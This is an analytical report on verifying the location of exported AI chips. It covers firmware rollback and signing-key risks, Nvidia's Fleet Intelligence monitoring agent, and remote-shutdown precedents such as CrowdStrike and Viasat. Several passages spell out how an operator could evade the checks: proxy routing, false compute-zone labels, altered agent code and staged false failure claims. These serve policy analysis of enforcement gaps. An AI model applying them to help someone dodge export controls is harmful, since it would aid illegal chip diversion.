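Rollback protection conflicts with a cautious rollout. Operators sometimes need to return to an older version when a new release causes problems, and Nvidia's B200 guide includes a procedure for forcing a downgrade. If the operator raises the minimum firmware version during installation, as Petrie suggests, it loses this option when it is most likely to need it. It would be safer to raise the minimum only after the rollout is complete and the fleet has proved stable. Until then, an operator could remove the check by downgrading, but the next attestation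 would reveal the older firmware.

Old firmware is more dangerous if it has a security flaw, because the operator might use the flaw to extract the chip's key or forge its reports. Petrie explains that a flawed release can remain useful to an attacker indefinitely on any chip whose minimum allowed version is not above it. A fix in the next version does not protect a chip whose owner never installs it. The owner can still choose the flawed release, which the chip accepts because its signature is genuine and its version number is high enough.

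Researchers disagree about whether the H100's protection is good enough. Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief for one model of the H100, which lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation, and concludes that the chip has the most important features his design needs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also find that the H100 appears to have rollback protection, but they judge it "likely not sufficiently secure" and say that new chips might be needed.

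The disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions about the attacker. Petrie accepts that his design is vulnerable to physical attacks, but thinks they might need expensive equipment and be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart assume that a leading state has the chips and may spend billions of dollars to defeat the check. They report no attack on the H100's rollback protection. They doubt existing chips largely because the chips apparently haven't been tested with extreme rigor.

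For export control, Petrie's assumption fits a broker who resells servers, and Scher and Thiergart's fits a government that wants to help its companies use smuggled chips. An H100 update would probably hinder the broker, but relying on it against the government would be unwise, especially since a way to defeat it on one chip might work on every chip of the same model.

Scher and Thiergart's alternative is to fit a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips. They estimate that development would take one to two years, and production and installation about another year. But installers would need physical access to every chip, so the retrofit cannot cover chips that inspectors have not found.

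### Custody of the signing keys

All these protections depend on the chipmaker's private signing key. Petrie warns that an attacker could steal the key, or persuade an employee to sign modified firmware or add a backdoor. Every chip that trusts the key would accept this firmware, which could then falsify the chip's reports or stop it from working.

The thief would still have to install the firmware, which for an outsider means getting the BMC password or breaking into the operator's network. According to Nvidia's GB200 guide, all the compute trays in its DGX systems have the same default password, so the password provides little protection if the operator leaves it unchanged. A dishonest operator would face no such obstacle to installing forged firmware on its own chips.

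In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and then leaked stolen files, including two code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. One of the group's demands was that Nvidia remove its limit on cryptocurrency mining with its gaming GPUs.

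The theft shows that a large chipmaker can fail to protect its signing keys, and that an expiry date is no use if devices ignore it. The leaked certificates were for Windows software, so the theft is not evidence that anyone could forge data-centre firmware. The group's demand is also relevant to location checks, because a restriction built into a chip gives people who want to use the chip freely a reason to attack the company that controls it.

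Chipmakers can reduce the risk by keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key, and by requiring several people to approve each signature. Petrie suggests that several regulators, or a fraction such as two-thirds of them, sign each licence in his scheme. The same rule could apply to firmware, so that one stolen key or one bribed employee would not be enough to get an unauthorized update signed.

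Replacing a stolen key is harder than guarding it, because every device has to be updated to reject the old one. Firmware updates can change which keys a device accepts. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* records that a routine release in July 2026 added a Microsoft key to those the server's startup software accepts, in a change signed with Nvidia's higher-level key. However, chips that never receive an update rejecting a stolen key will continue to accept it. If a thief obtains the higher-level key, the device cannot distinguish the thief's instructions from Nvidia's.

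### Does the update create new risks?

The Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that a location check only extends chips' existing attestation functions and introduces "no new hardware vulnerabilities". This is true of the hardware, which a software update cannot change, but the new code may contain mistakes. Because every chip of the same model would run that code, one mistake could affect them all.

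The size of this risk depends on the design. If a program on the host handles the connection and passes the chip only a random number to sign, the chip does little beyond what it already does for attestation. An attacker would first have to get through the host, and could then do little with a 32-byte number. The risk is greater if the chip's own firmware interprets messages from landmarks, because an error in that code could give an attacker access to the layer beneath the operating system. Avellar and Grunewald's limited interface would help to contain such errors.

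Adding a location check through the existing update channel would not create the risk of a stolen signing key, since a thief with Nvidia's firmware key could already forge updates for H100s. Operators would, however, lose some control over what runs on their chips. At present, they can test a release for months, skip it or often go back to the previous one. A compulsory check would bring deadlines and a higher minimum firmware version, so operators could no longer refuse updates.

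### Chips the update does not reach

A single update would not cover the world's AI chips. Owners of Dell servers get H100 firmware from Dell, according to its *PowerEdge* guidance on GPU updates. In another *PowerEdge* notice, Dell explains that its H100 update package can fail when the operator installs it through the management controller, because the controller does not list the GPU board while the server is switched off. AMD (2025) supplies a different tool and different firmware for its MI200 series. Even among Nvidia's GB200 systems, DGX and non-DGX models need different packages. Each combination requires its own tests, and manufacturers may have little interest in supporting old models.

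Isolated data centres can install the update because staff can bring the package in on a drive and the chip can verify its signature offline. But the chips there can't answer location checks from a landmark outside. O'Gara and colleagues also ask whether location checks can scale to millions of chips, so installing the update would be only part of the work even for chips with a good connection.

Owners may decline to install the update. Petrie would prefer a legal requirement to update. If that is impossible, he suggests that owners who refuse should lose their "presumption of approval", under which BIS normally grants their applications to buy more chips. He also mentions making the update a condition of the warranty. A chipmaker could go further and bundle the check with drivers or security fixes that owners need.

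| Method | Who has a reason to comply | Who it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Companies that US authorities can punish | Hidden owners and those beyond practical reach |
| Condition for future purchases | Foreign buyers who want more chips | Shell companies that buy once, second-hand owners, US owners |
| Condition of warranty | Owners who expect repairs | Holders of diverted chips or chips out of warranty |
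| Bundling with needed software | Anyone who wants the new software | Owners content with old versions |

A US legal requirement can be enforced abroad to some extent. Avellar and Grunewald explain that export rules still apply to goods after they leave the country, so foreign resellers are liable too. BIS can impose civil penalties on them by itself, but an arrest requires an indictment and extradition. Penalties and arrests are of little use against an owner whom BIS cannot identify.

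The threat of losing the warranty would do little to make owners install the update. At an annual replacement rate of 0.45%, the owner of 1,000 GPUs worth $30 million would need four or five new ones a year, at a cost of about $135,000. A company that had smuggled its chips would gladly pay $135,000 a year to avoid a location check, and it probably couldn't make a warranty claim anyway.

Bundling is the only one of these methods likely to influence people who hold diverted chips, because they also want software that runs the latest AI models. It works only if the release contains something they need. Nvidia's July 2026 release for the H100 had no fixes for the GPU tray, so an owner lost little by not updating that tray. Bundling could also weaken security, because owners who refuse the location check would go without the fixes that come with it, and attackers could exploit flaws that Nvidia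 has already repaired.

An update would not expose the smuggled chips already in China, because a chip's holder can block the landmarks' messages so that even an updated chip doesn't respond. But it can reduce the number of other chips that are unresponsive. Suppose a registry lists a million exported chips, of which 20,000 are in China and never respond. If 70% of the remaining 980,000 have the update and respond, 314,000 chips are unresponsive and only about 6% of these are in China. If 99% respond, fewer than 30,000 are unresponsive and two-thirds of them are in China. BIS could realistically investigate a list like that, but only if nearly every honest owner had installed the update.

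## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, from optional tool to requirement

Nvidia's own verification software, Fleet Intelligence, is a lighter approach than a firmware update. It consists of a host agent that operators install on their servers and a cloud service that receives the agent's reports. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as an optional maintenance tool. Less than a year later, the company announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States to use it.

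### December 2025 to November 2026

In December 2025, Reuters reported in an article carried by The Standard that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country its chips were operating in. In an announcement that month, Nvidia described an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for tracking power use, finding hot spots and identifying failing parts. The announcement did not mention smuggling, and the closest it came to discussing location was describing a dashboard that groups servers by "compute zone". Nvidia also denied that its GPUs contain kill switches, which Chinese regulators had already questioned the company about.

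Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). It is free for owners and operators of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and for cloud customers who rent them. Nvidia based it partly on its experience running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud, and tested it with early customers such as the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

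The first sign of a requirement came in early November. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Bloomberg reported that computing providers in South-East Asia now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Providers could still decline to register and go without the title.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all non-US neoclouds, which are cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia said the purpose was to let customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, and created the post of chief compliance officer.

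Bloomberg saw the programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). Political pressure probably helped bring it about. The next day, Mollman reports, House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. Nvidia may have had few technical doubts to overcome. Representative Foster says its staff had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

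At the time of the announcement, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000. Data centres hold millions of AI chips, so the software can have reached only a few per cent of them. Nvidia did not break the figure down by country, but coverage may be lower still in the places that worry BIS, since at least one early user, Lambda, is a US company.

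### What the requirement leaves open

Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must comply, which GPU generations the requirement covers, or what happens to operators that decline, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out. It also has not said whether BIS will receive data outside audits.

Voltgrid News calls the software "a condition of buying", but Nvidia did not go that far in its statement. The difference matters for older equipment. If the requirement applies only to new orders, a neocloud that bought 10,000 H100s in 2024 and wants no more chips could ignore it. If it applies to everything a neocloud owns, Nvidia needs a way to pressure companies that have already paid. It could withhold partner status, technical support or future deliveries, but it has not announced that it will.

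The word "neocloud" is also ambiguous. Megaspeed would presumably count as one, but a university or bank that runs its own servers would not, and neither would a shell company posing as an ordinary business. It is unclear whether a US neocloud with a data centre in Malaysia would have to install the agent there. A smuggler who knows what the requirement covers can buy chips in a way that avoids it.

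The requirement is company policy, so Nvidia can grant exceptions or drop it. BIS cannot penalise a neocloud merely for breaking Nvidia's rule, but it can still punish an illegal transfer of the chips.

### From the server to Nvidia's cloud

The operator installs the agent either as an ordinary Linux package or with Helm, a tool for deploying programs across a cluster of servers. Helm suits large fleets because one set of instructions can install the agent on thousands of machines. Installation requires administrator access to the server. A preliminary test then checks that the server has a supported GPU and a recent enough driver. The standard instructions don't include restarting the server, whereas a firmware update can take an H100 server offline for 90 minutes or more.

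Next, the operator enrols the machine. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the operator uses Nvidia's website to create a token, a secret code with an expiry date, and gives it to the agent in a command. The token links the server to the operator's account. The operator also gives the agent two labels, a "node group" for similar machines and a "compute zone" for machines in the same place. The server appears on the operator's dashboard within about five minutes.

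From then on, the agent measures the GPUs' power use, temperature, utilisation and errors, along with the state of the processors, disks and network. The agent uses less than 100 MB of memory and less than 1% of the processor's capacity, according to Nvidia's *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026). That is trivial for an AI server, so operators have little reason to refuse the agent on performance grounds.

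The integrity check is the part of Fleet Intelligence most like the attestation described earlier. Once a day, or whenever the operator asks, the agent collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with "reference integrity manifests", files of expected values that Nvidia generates when it builds the GPU's startup firmware, and returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence. A daily check is frequent enough for export control, since moving a rack of servers to another country usually takes longer than a day.

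Nvidia controls nearly every step of this check. It makes the chip, signs the firmware, publishes the expected values, runs the verifier and stores the results. This is convenient for a customer who trusts Nvidia and mainly fears tampering by others, but it provides no independent evidence to a government that suspects Nvidia of overlooking diversion.

The service can also produce an inventory report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature, a feature that Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list under version 1.5. This could give BIS the list of current stock that its inspectors lack. An inspector could choose 20 servers at random from the signed list and ask to see them. The signature shows that the operator has not edited the report since Nvidia issued it, but the contents could still be false because some of them came from the operator.

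### Older chips get monitoring without attestation

Fleet Intelligence began with three generations of GPU, and Nvidia later added two older ones. Only the newest generations get the integrity check.

| GPU generation | Examples | Monitoring | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes, since service version 1.4 | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40, L40S | Yes, since service version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
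| Blackwell | B200, GB200 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPUs | Yes | Yes |

This is a large gap, because proposals for checking installed chips have mostly concerned the H100, which can already sign attestation evidence. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide says the agent's attestation applies only to systems that are not in confidential computing mode, which hides a customer's data from the server's owner. The gap may exist because Hopper chips, including the H100, attest only in that mode, but the guide gives no reason. In December 2025 an Nvidia official told Reuters that the company was examining options for older chips.

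The restriction also affects newer chips. If a neocloud rents out Blackwell servers in confidential computing mode, perhaps to a hospital or a bank, the agent would apparently produce no integrity result for them. The neocloud's records could therefore have gaps for its most security-conscious customers.

Without attestation, a report about a Hopper chip is only as reliable as the program that sends it. Someone could write a program that imitates the agent and reports a thousand healthy H100s that do not exist. Nvidia has data from many real fleets for comparison, so it might notice implausible temperatures or duplicate serial numbers, but a careful forger could copy the readings of real servers.

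### Is the location measured or declared?

Public accounts differ on how Fleet Intelligence determines a chip's location. According to Reuters, Nvidia planned to estimate it from the time the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services do. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also describes a delay-based method. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* cites a broader description from Nvidia, in which location comes from network telemetry and "system configuration data" rather than GPS.

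Nvidia's documentation puts much more emphasis on compute zones. The *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines a compute zone as a group of machines in similar locations, such as the same data centre, state or country. In that version, the operator assigned machines to zones by hand on the website.

Since version 1.4.2 of the service, the agent has supplied the label. The release notes call this automatic, but the installation instructions tell the operator to pass the zone to the agent during enrolment, so an operator in Shenzhen could enter "Johor". If the operator gives no zone, the machine appears as "Unassigned".

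The service also stores a separate location for each machine and each zone. Version 1.9 renamed these fields from "geoLocation" to "location" and from "computeZoneGeoLocation" to "computeZoneLocation". The release notes do not explain whether the values come from signal delay, the machine's internet address or the operator's label. An auditor would need to know, because a reported location could be either a measurement or the operator's claim.

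| Information | Where it comes from | What a dishonest operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware of a Blackwell or Rubin chip | The chip's signature | Withhold it, but not forge it without the key |
| Identity of an older chip | The agent's reading of the server | Alter the agent and invent a chip |
| Compute zone | The operator's label | Enter any place |
| Internet address | The connection that reaches Nvidia | Send the traffic through another country |
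| Signal delay | Nvidia's timing, according to Reuters | Add delay, or relay the traffic if the timing does not include the chip's signature |
| Time of the last report | Nvidia's service | Stop reporting, or report from somewhere else |

The internet address is weak evidence of location because the agent can send its reports through a proxy, an intermediate server that forwards traffic. The reports would then reach the service from the proxy's address. Nvidia includes a proxy in its sample settings, and many companies use one for ordinary security reasons. A server in Shenzhen that reported through a proxy in Johor would appear to be in Malaysia, and its GPUs would still pass the daily integrity check because they are genuine.

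Timing would expose this trick only if Nvidia measured how long the GPU took to return a fresh signature, because the proxy could not shorten the trip to Shenzhen and back. If Nvidia timed only the connection to the proxy, the reply would seem to come from Johor. Reuters reported that the software would use the GPUs' confidential computing capabilities, which suggests that Nvidia had a signed reply in mind, but the article does not describe the exchange. The agent cannot attest Hopper and older chips, so Nvidia would have no such signature to time for them.

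Even a sound timing measurement can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, relayed by Voltgrid News. This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China, but not to tell neighbouring warehouses in Johor apart. The measurement also doesn't identify the customer renting the chip.

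### An agent on the suspect's machine

A server's owner can limit what the agent reports just by changing its settings. Nvidia's *Configuration* guide explains that these are in a file on the server and that changes take effect when the owner restarts the agent. The owner can choose which components the agent monitors, switch off event reports and change how often it collects data. Nvidia's *Architecture* guide lists sending data to a remote service as optional. The owner can also remove the agent entirely with a single command.

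These choices make sense for a maintenance tool. A bank might want to keep some data inside its own network, which it can do by having the agent write its results to local files. In export control, however, the same choices let the party under suspicion decide what the verifier receives. Nvidia could require particular settings, but an owner can still modify the agent's published source code. The modified agent could, for instance, report that a busy GPU is idle, because the chip signs the evidence for the integrity check but not the ordinary measurements.

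One remedy would be to attest the agent as well as the GPU. Intel already offers a "composite" check that covers both a protected virtual machine and the GPU attached to it. If the agent ran inside such a virtual machine, Nvidia could confirm that the operator had not altered the agent. However, the owner could still switch the agent off, and Fleet Intelligence's own attestation does not currently work in confidential computing mode.

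Nvidia has also begun to collect some information from outside the operating system. The release notes for version 1.8 mention an "out-of-band collector" that reads the health of firmware components, presumably through the server's management controller. This collector could keep working after someone deletes the host agent, but the operator also controls the management network and can disconnect it.

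### What open code can confirm

Nvidia says the agent is read-only and cannot change how a GPU works. Outsiders can test much of this claim because Nvidia publishes the agent's source code under the Apache licence, which allows anyone to inspect, change and redistribute it. A security researcher can search the code for commands that would stop a GPU or alter its settings. An operator can write a sample of the output to a file to see what the agent would send, and can build the program from the published code instead of using Nvidia's ready-made package.

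The package that most operators install requires more trust. Nvidia publishes a hash of each file so that operators can detect a damaged or altered download, but a matching hash does not prove that Nvidia built the file from its published code. The installation also adds supporting software from Nvidia, including a GPU management package with "proprietary" in its name. Operators who read the agent's code learn little about closed software that runs next to it.

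Inspecting one version of the software also doesn't show what later versions will do. However, Nvidia tells owners who use the Linux packages to install each new version themselves, so a new function can't reach the server unless the owner acts. This is a useful safeguard against a hidden off switch, but it would be weaker if Nvidia made prompt updates part of the requirement, because owners would have less time to examine each release before they had to install it.

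Read-only software can also have security flaws. According to the changelog in Nvidia's *Releases*, version 1.3.0 of the agent fixed a vulnerability to SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into an ordinary request. An earlier update to the service's software blocked access to the agent from outside its container in Helm installations. The entries don't show that anyone exploited these weaknesses, but they do show that even a program with no off switch can be a target. Publishing the code lets outsiders, including attackers, find such flaws.

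Customers cannot use the agent's code to verify the broader claim that Nvidia's GPUs have no kill switch, because that depends on the chip and its firmware, which Nvidia keeps closed. They cannot inspect the cloud service either. Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* guide divides Fleet Intelligence into the agent on the customer's servers and the service that Nvidia hosts, and the company has described only the agent as open source. A customer can check what leaves its server but has to trust Nvidia about how the company calculates a location and who sees the result.

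There is therefore good evidence that the agent adds no direct means of stopping a chip, at least in the versions people can inspect. But the agent's code provides no evidence about whether Nvidia has hidden a switch in its firmware.

### Missing and stale reports

When Nvidia announced the software, critics objected that smugglers would not install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* called the software's optional status a "catch" that might make it less useful against smuggling. The critics were right about a voluntary tool, which many honest companies would not install either.

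If enrolment is required, Nvidia can question customers whose servers don't enrol. Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia buys 1,000 servers with 8,000 GPUs and enrols only 600 of the servers within three months. Nvidia can ask where the other 400 are. The neocloud may be waiting for electricity or cooling equipment, but an inspector can check this. Nvidia would have to combine its own sales records with those of the server manufacturers through which it sells many of its chips to notice the shortfall.

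Servers that enrol and later disappear leave more evidence. The service records when each agent last reported, and its dashboard charts the percentage of machines online over the past ten days. If 200 of the neocloud's servers stopped reporting on the same weekend, investigators could compare the date with shipping documents or the building's electricity use.

Small thefts would be harder to notice. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate mentioned earlier, the neocloud would replace about 36 of its 8,000 GPUs a year. An operator who claimed 72 failures could divert 36 working chips, worth about $1.1 million at $30,000 each, without attracting much attention. That would be a minor loss for export control compared with the alleged diversions in the Super Micro case, which were worth hundreds of millions of dollars and involved too many servers to pass off as ordinary breakdowns.

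Reports also stop for innocent reasons, which have included faults in Fleet Intelligence itself. Before version 1.4, if the software could not detect one of a machine's GPUs, the machine failed to send its initial information about any of them. Version 1.9 fixed a fault that kept some machines in Kubernetes clusters from enrolling. An earlier fault gave GB200 chips duplicate serial numbers in the inventory, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for fraud. Nvidia has fixed all of these faults, but software this new will have others.

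The records also have to last long enough for an investigation. Operators can set the service to remove machines that have been offline for a certain time. Nvidia leaves this setting off by default, keeps a list of the removals and still shows the removed machines in inventory reports. In version 1.1, the service kept data for 365 days unless the customer chose another period, but prosecutors often take longer than that to build a case. An auditor who wanted evidence that machines had gradually disappeared would be better off collecting signed inventory reports every few months than relying on the operator's settings.

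A smuggler's best option may be to keep the servers reporting. Genuine Blackwell servers in China could pass the integrity check every day through a proxy, with a Malaysian compute zone on every report. They would then look better than an honest fleet with a poor connection. With no gap in reporting to raise suspicion, a verifier would have to rely on signal timing or a site visit. Nvidia's plan to continue site visits is therefore important. Finding an empty room where the dashboard shows 500 healthy servers would be strong evidence of diversion.

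### Customers' reactions

The few public reactions from customers are mostly favourable. Chuan Li, chief scientific officer at Lambda, praised the software for giving "end-to-end visibility" of Lambda's Blackwell and Hopper GPUs and for catching early signs of failure. Nvidia published the endorsement in its launch post, and it concerns maintenance. Still, it suggests that some companies would run the agent even if it weren't required, which would make fleets that don't report easier to notice.

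Richard Rudometkin was more guarded about the wider crackdown. He is vice president of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois supplier with customers in South-East Asia and a regional hub in Malaysia. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), he called new US rules on the region "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks, and worried about "vilifying an entire region". He was more willing to accept Fleet Intelligence. If a promise to install it would help his customers get approval for GPUs, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it".

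His condition is commercial, and Nvidia cannot meet it alone because BIS decides on export licences. Nvidia's announcement contains no promise that BIS will treat an enrolled fleet more favourably. If BIS did, honest neoclouds would have a reason to install the agent quickly and keep it running. Without that benefit, they would take on extra work and disclose more about their business mainly to stay on good terms with their supplier.

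## How fleets of other machines were disabled from a distance

The Fleet Intelligence agent cannot stop a GPU, but the chip's firmware can, and an operator's management tools can switch off thousands of servers at once. Similar channels have disabled large numbers of other machines. A faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in 2024. In 2022, intruders cut off tens of thousands of satellite modems, and a remote lock reportedly kept stolen harvesters from starting. In 2025, Norwegian tests suggested that a Chinese manufacturer could stop its electric buses from abroad.

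A shutdown is accidental if the party that controls the channel makes a mistake, hostile if an intruder takes over the channel, and deliberate if the party that controls it decides to stop the machines. A safeguard against one cause may be useless against another. For example, a digital signature prevents an intruder from passing off forged firmware as the vendor's, but it doesn't protect against the vendor's own mistakes or decisions.

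### CrowdStrike's faulty file

CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for signs of attack on customers' computers. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch every program that starts and every file that changes. When an ordinary program fails, usually only that program crashes, but a failure in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. New versions of the program went through long tests, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Between versions, the company sent small files describing newly discovered attack methods. It classed these files as configuration data, not code, and customers could not delay them.

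CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch from February 2024. A new type of file could specify 21 values for Falcon to check, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because every test and every early file had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never looked up the missing value. On 19 July a new file required a specific 21st value. Falcon read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike checked such files with a separate program before release, but that program was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

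CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then it had sent more than 8 million Windows systems (the figure given in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*) into a loop of crashes and restarts, an average of more than 100,000 a minute.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did little to repair the others. Falcon loads early during startup to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs, so an affected computer usually crashed again before it could download the corrected file. Some recovered after several restarts. For many of the rest, someone had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, which also required a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. It took until 29 July for about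 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon to come back online.

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it. It also started releasing these files in stages and let customers choose when and where to install them. Two outside security companies began reviewing the code and the release process.

A staged rollout would have worked unusually well here, because the fault crashed affected computers almost as soon as they used the file. A small first stage can miss rare faults, but a few dozen machines would have revealed this one within minutes. Even one realistic test in CrowdStrike's laboratory would probably have caught it.

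The faulty file could not have crashed most AI servers. They generally run Linux, and CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that Linux systems do not use that type of file. But a location check for AI chips could create a similar weakness. It would need a list of landmarks, their keys and the time limits for replies, and this list would change more often than the firmware. The chipmaker might be tempted to send updates automatically because they are only data. If the firmware mishandled an unexpected entry, a routine update could stop chips whose firmware had passed a careful rollout months earlier. New lists therefore need the same staged rollout as new code.

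AI operators would have an advantage in repairing the damage, because they can reach a server through its BMC, a separate management computer, even when the operating system will not start. Suppose a faulty driver prevents all 12,500 servers in a fleet of 100,000 GPUs from starting. At 15 minutes per server, 20 technicians would need about 20 working days to repair them by hand. If the servers came back at a steady rate, each would be idle for ten days on average, and the company would lose about $48 million of computing time at $2 per GPU-hour. Through the BMCs, staff could repair thousands of servers at once with a script. If that took a day, the loss would be at most $4.8 million. A fault in the BMC's own firmware would remove this advantage, and the H100 update described earlier includes new BMC firmware.

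### The attack on Viasat's modems

An intruder can disable a network's machines without a faulty update if the network already has commands that can do so. This happened to KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the US company Viasat, on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The attack cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe.

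According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers used a misconfigured remote-access device to get into the network that staff used to manage customers' modems. From there they sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data that the modems needed to connect. Modems had been dropping off the network gradually, but from about 04:15 UTC they dropped off in much larger numbers for about 45 minutes.

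Viasat found no sign that the attackers had altered the modems' firmware or used the normal update process, so stronger protection of signing keys would probably not have helped. In a later talk, summarised in DEF CON's *Defending KA-SAT*, Viasat's security chief said the attack involved malware on the modems. Both accounts can be true if the attackers used the management commands to deliver the malware. Either way, the attackers controlled the modems through the management network.

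The commands did no permanent damage, and a factory reset could restore a modem. Some modems recovered through over-the-air updates, but Viasat judged that replacement would be quickest for others and had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems by the end of March. It sold the service through distributors and did not normally deal with the households with broken modems.

The attack on the modems also cut the remote connection between Enercon, a German manufacturer, and about 5,800 of its wind turbines, which had a combined capacity of about 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating electricity because they could run automatically, but technicians could no longer monitor or reset them remotely. If Enercon had designed the turbines to stop whenever they lost contact, the attack could have taken gigawatts of power off the grid.

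Like the turbines, chips with report-only location checks would keep running if the landmarks failed, although the verifier would lose information. A chip that needs regular permission to run would eventually stop without it, so an attacker could disable the chip by attacking the service that grants permission.

Viasat had bought the KA-SAT business in 2021, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of the satellite company Eutelsat, still ran the affected part of the network under a transition agreement. The services that Viasat managed directly were unaffected, perhaps because its security was better, or perhaps just because the attackers were not in that part of the network. The most obvious missing safeguard was a properly configured remote-access device. A limit on how many modems could receive a destructive command at once, or a rule that a second person must approve it, might also have contained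 the damage, though neither appears in Viasat's report.

Viasat had to continue repairs while under attack. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case page from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, cites a Reuters report that the company was still fending off attempts at interference on 30 March. In May, the United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia for the KA-SAT attack.

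In an AI data centre, the closest equivalent to Viasat's management network is the network that connects the BMCs. A BMC can cut a server's power and install firmware, so an intruder who controlled enough of them could stop a fleet without stealing Nvidia's signing key. This danger exists whether or not anyone checks the chips' location, but verification software could increase it by connecting the management network to an outside service. Fleet Intelligence's new "out-of-band collector" presumably reads data from the BMC, so it needs careful review. If an intruder could make it pass on commands as well as collect readings, they would have a route from the internet to the servers' power controls.

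Separate companies have separate management networks, so an intruder who wanted to stop the chips of ten neoclouds would have to break into all ten. If a chipmaker ran a central service that could send commands to every customer's servers, breaking into that service might be enough to stop them all.

### The harvesters from Melitopol

Some remote shutdowns are intentional, and most people would approve of the best-known one. In spring 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, that some of it travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves could not use it because someone had locked it remotely.

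The troops took 27 machines worth almost $5 million, according to the trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022). Satellite positioning tracked the machines to a village in Chechnya. World Agri-Tech's *Russian ag equipment theft in Ukraine thwarted* (2022) repeats CNN's account that the machines were idle at a farm near Grozny and that the thieves had apparently found consultants in Russia to help them bypass the lock. Even if that failed, they could sell the harvesters for parts.

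The evidence for this well-known story is fairly thin. CNN relied on an unnamed Ukrainian businessman, and the trade press and the German broadcaster DW repeated CNN's report. It is also unclear who sent the command. Farm Equipment says the dealer, Agrotek, sent it, but the quoted parts of the CNN report say only that the harvesters "were locked remotely". Agrotek may have needed John Deere's help.

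The dealer still owned the machines, so the lock helped their owner. But none of these accounts mentions a technical safeguard that would prevent the dealer or manufacturer from locking a harvester after selling it. A farmer who had bought one would have to rely on the sales contract, and on nobody locking the wrong machine by mistake.

This is the most attractive of the precedents for export control, because smuggled AI servers are also valuable goods in the wrong country. Eight GPUs at $30,000 each are worth $240,000, not much less than the $300,000 DW gives for one of the combine harvesters. A lock could make the servers much less useful to the buyer, though it would not bring them back.

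A smuggled data-centre GPU is harder to lock remotely than a modern harvester. The harvester works in open fields and has its own positioning equipment and wireless connection, so a dealer can track and lock it without the driver's cooperation. The GPU has no mobile connection of its own. It is switched off during shipping, and once installed it can receive only what its server passes on. The smuggler controls that server and can block a command to lock the chip.

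Smugglers could also afford to spend more on defeating a lock. If the consultants charged $1 million, unlocking 27 farm machines would cost about $37,000 per machine, while a method that worked on 8,000 identical GPUs would cost $125 per GPU.

### The bus maker's access

The dealer in Melitopol reportedly stopped machines that an invading army had stolen. Norwegian officials have considered the possibility that a foreign manufacturer could stop buses its own customers had bought.

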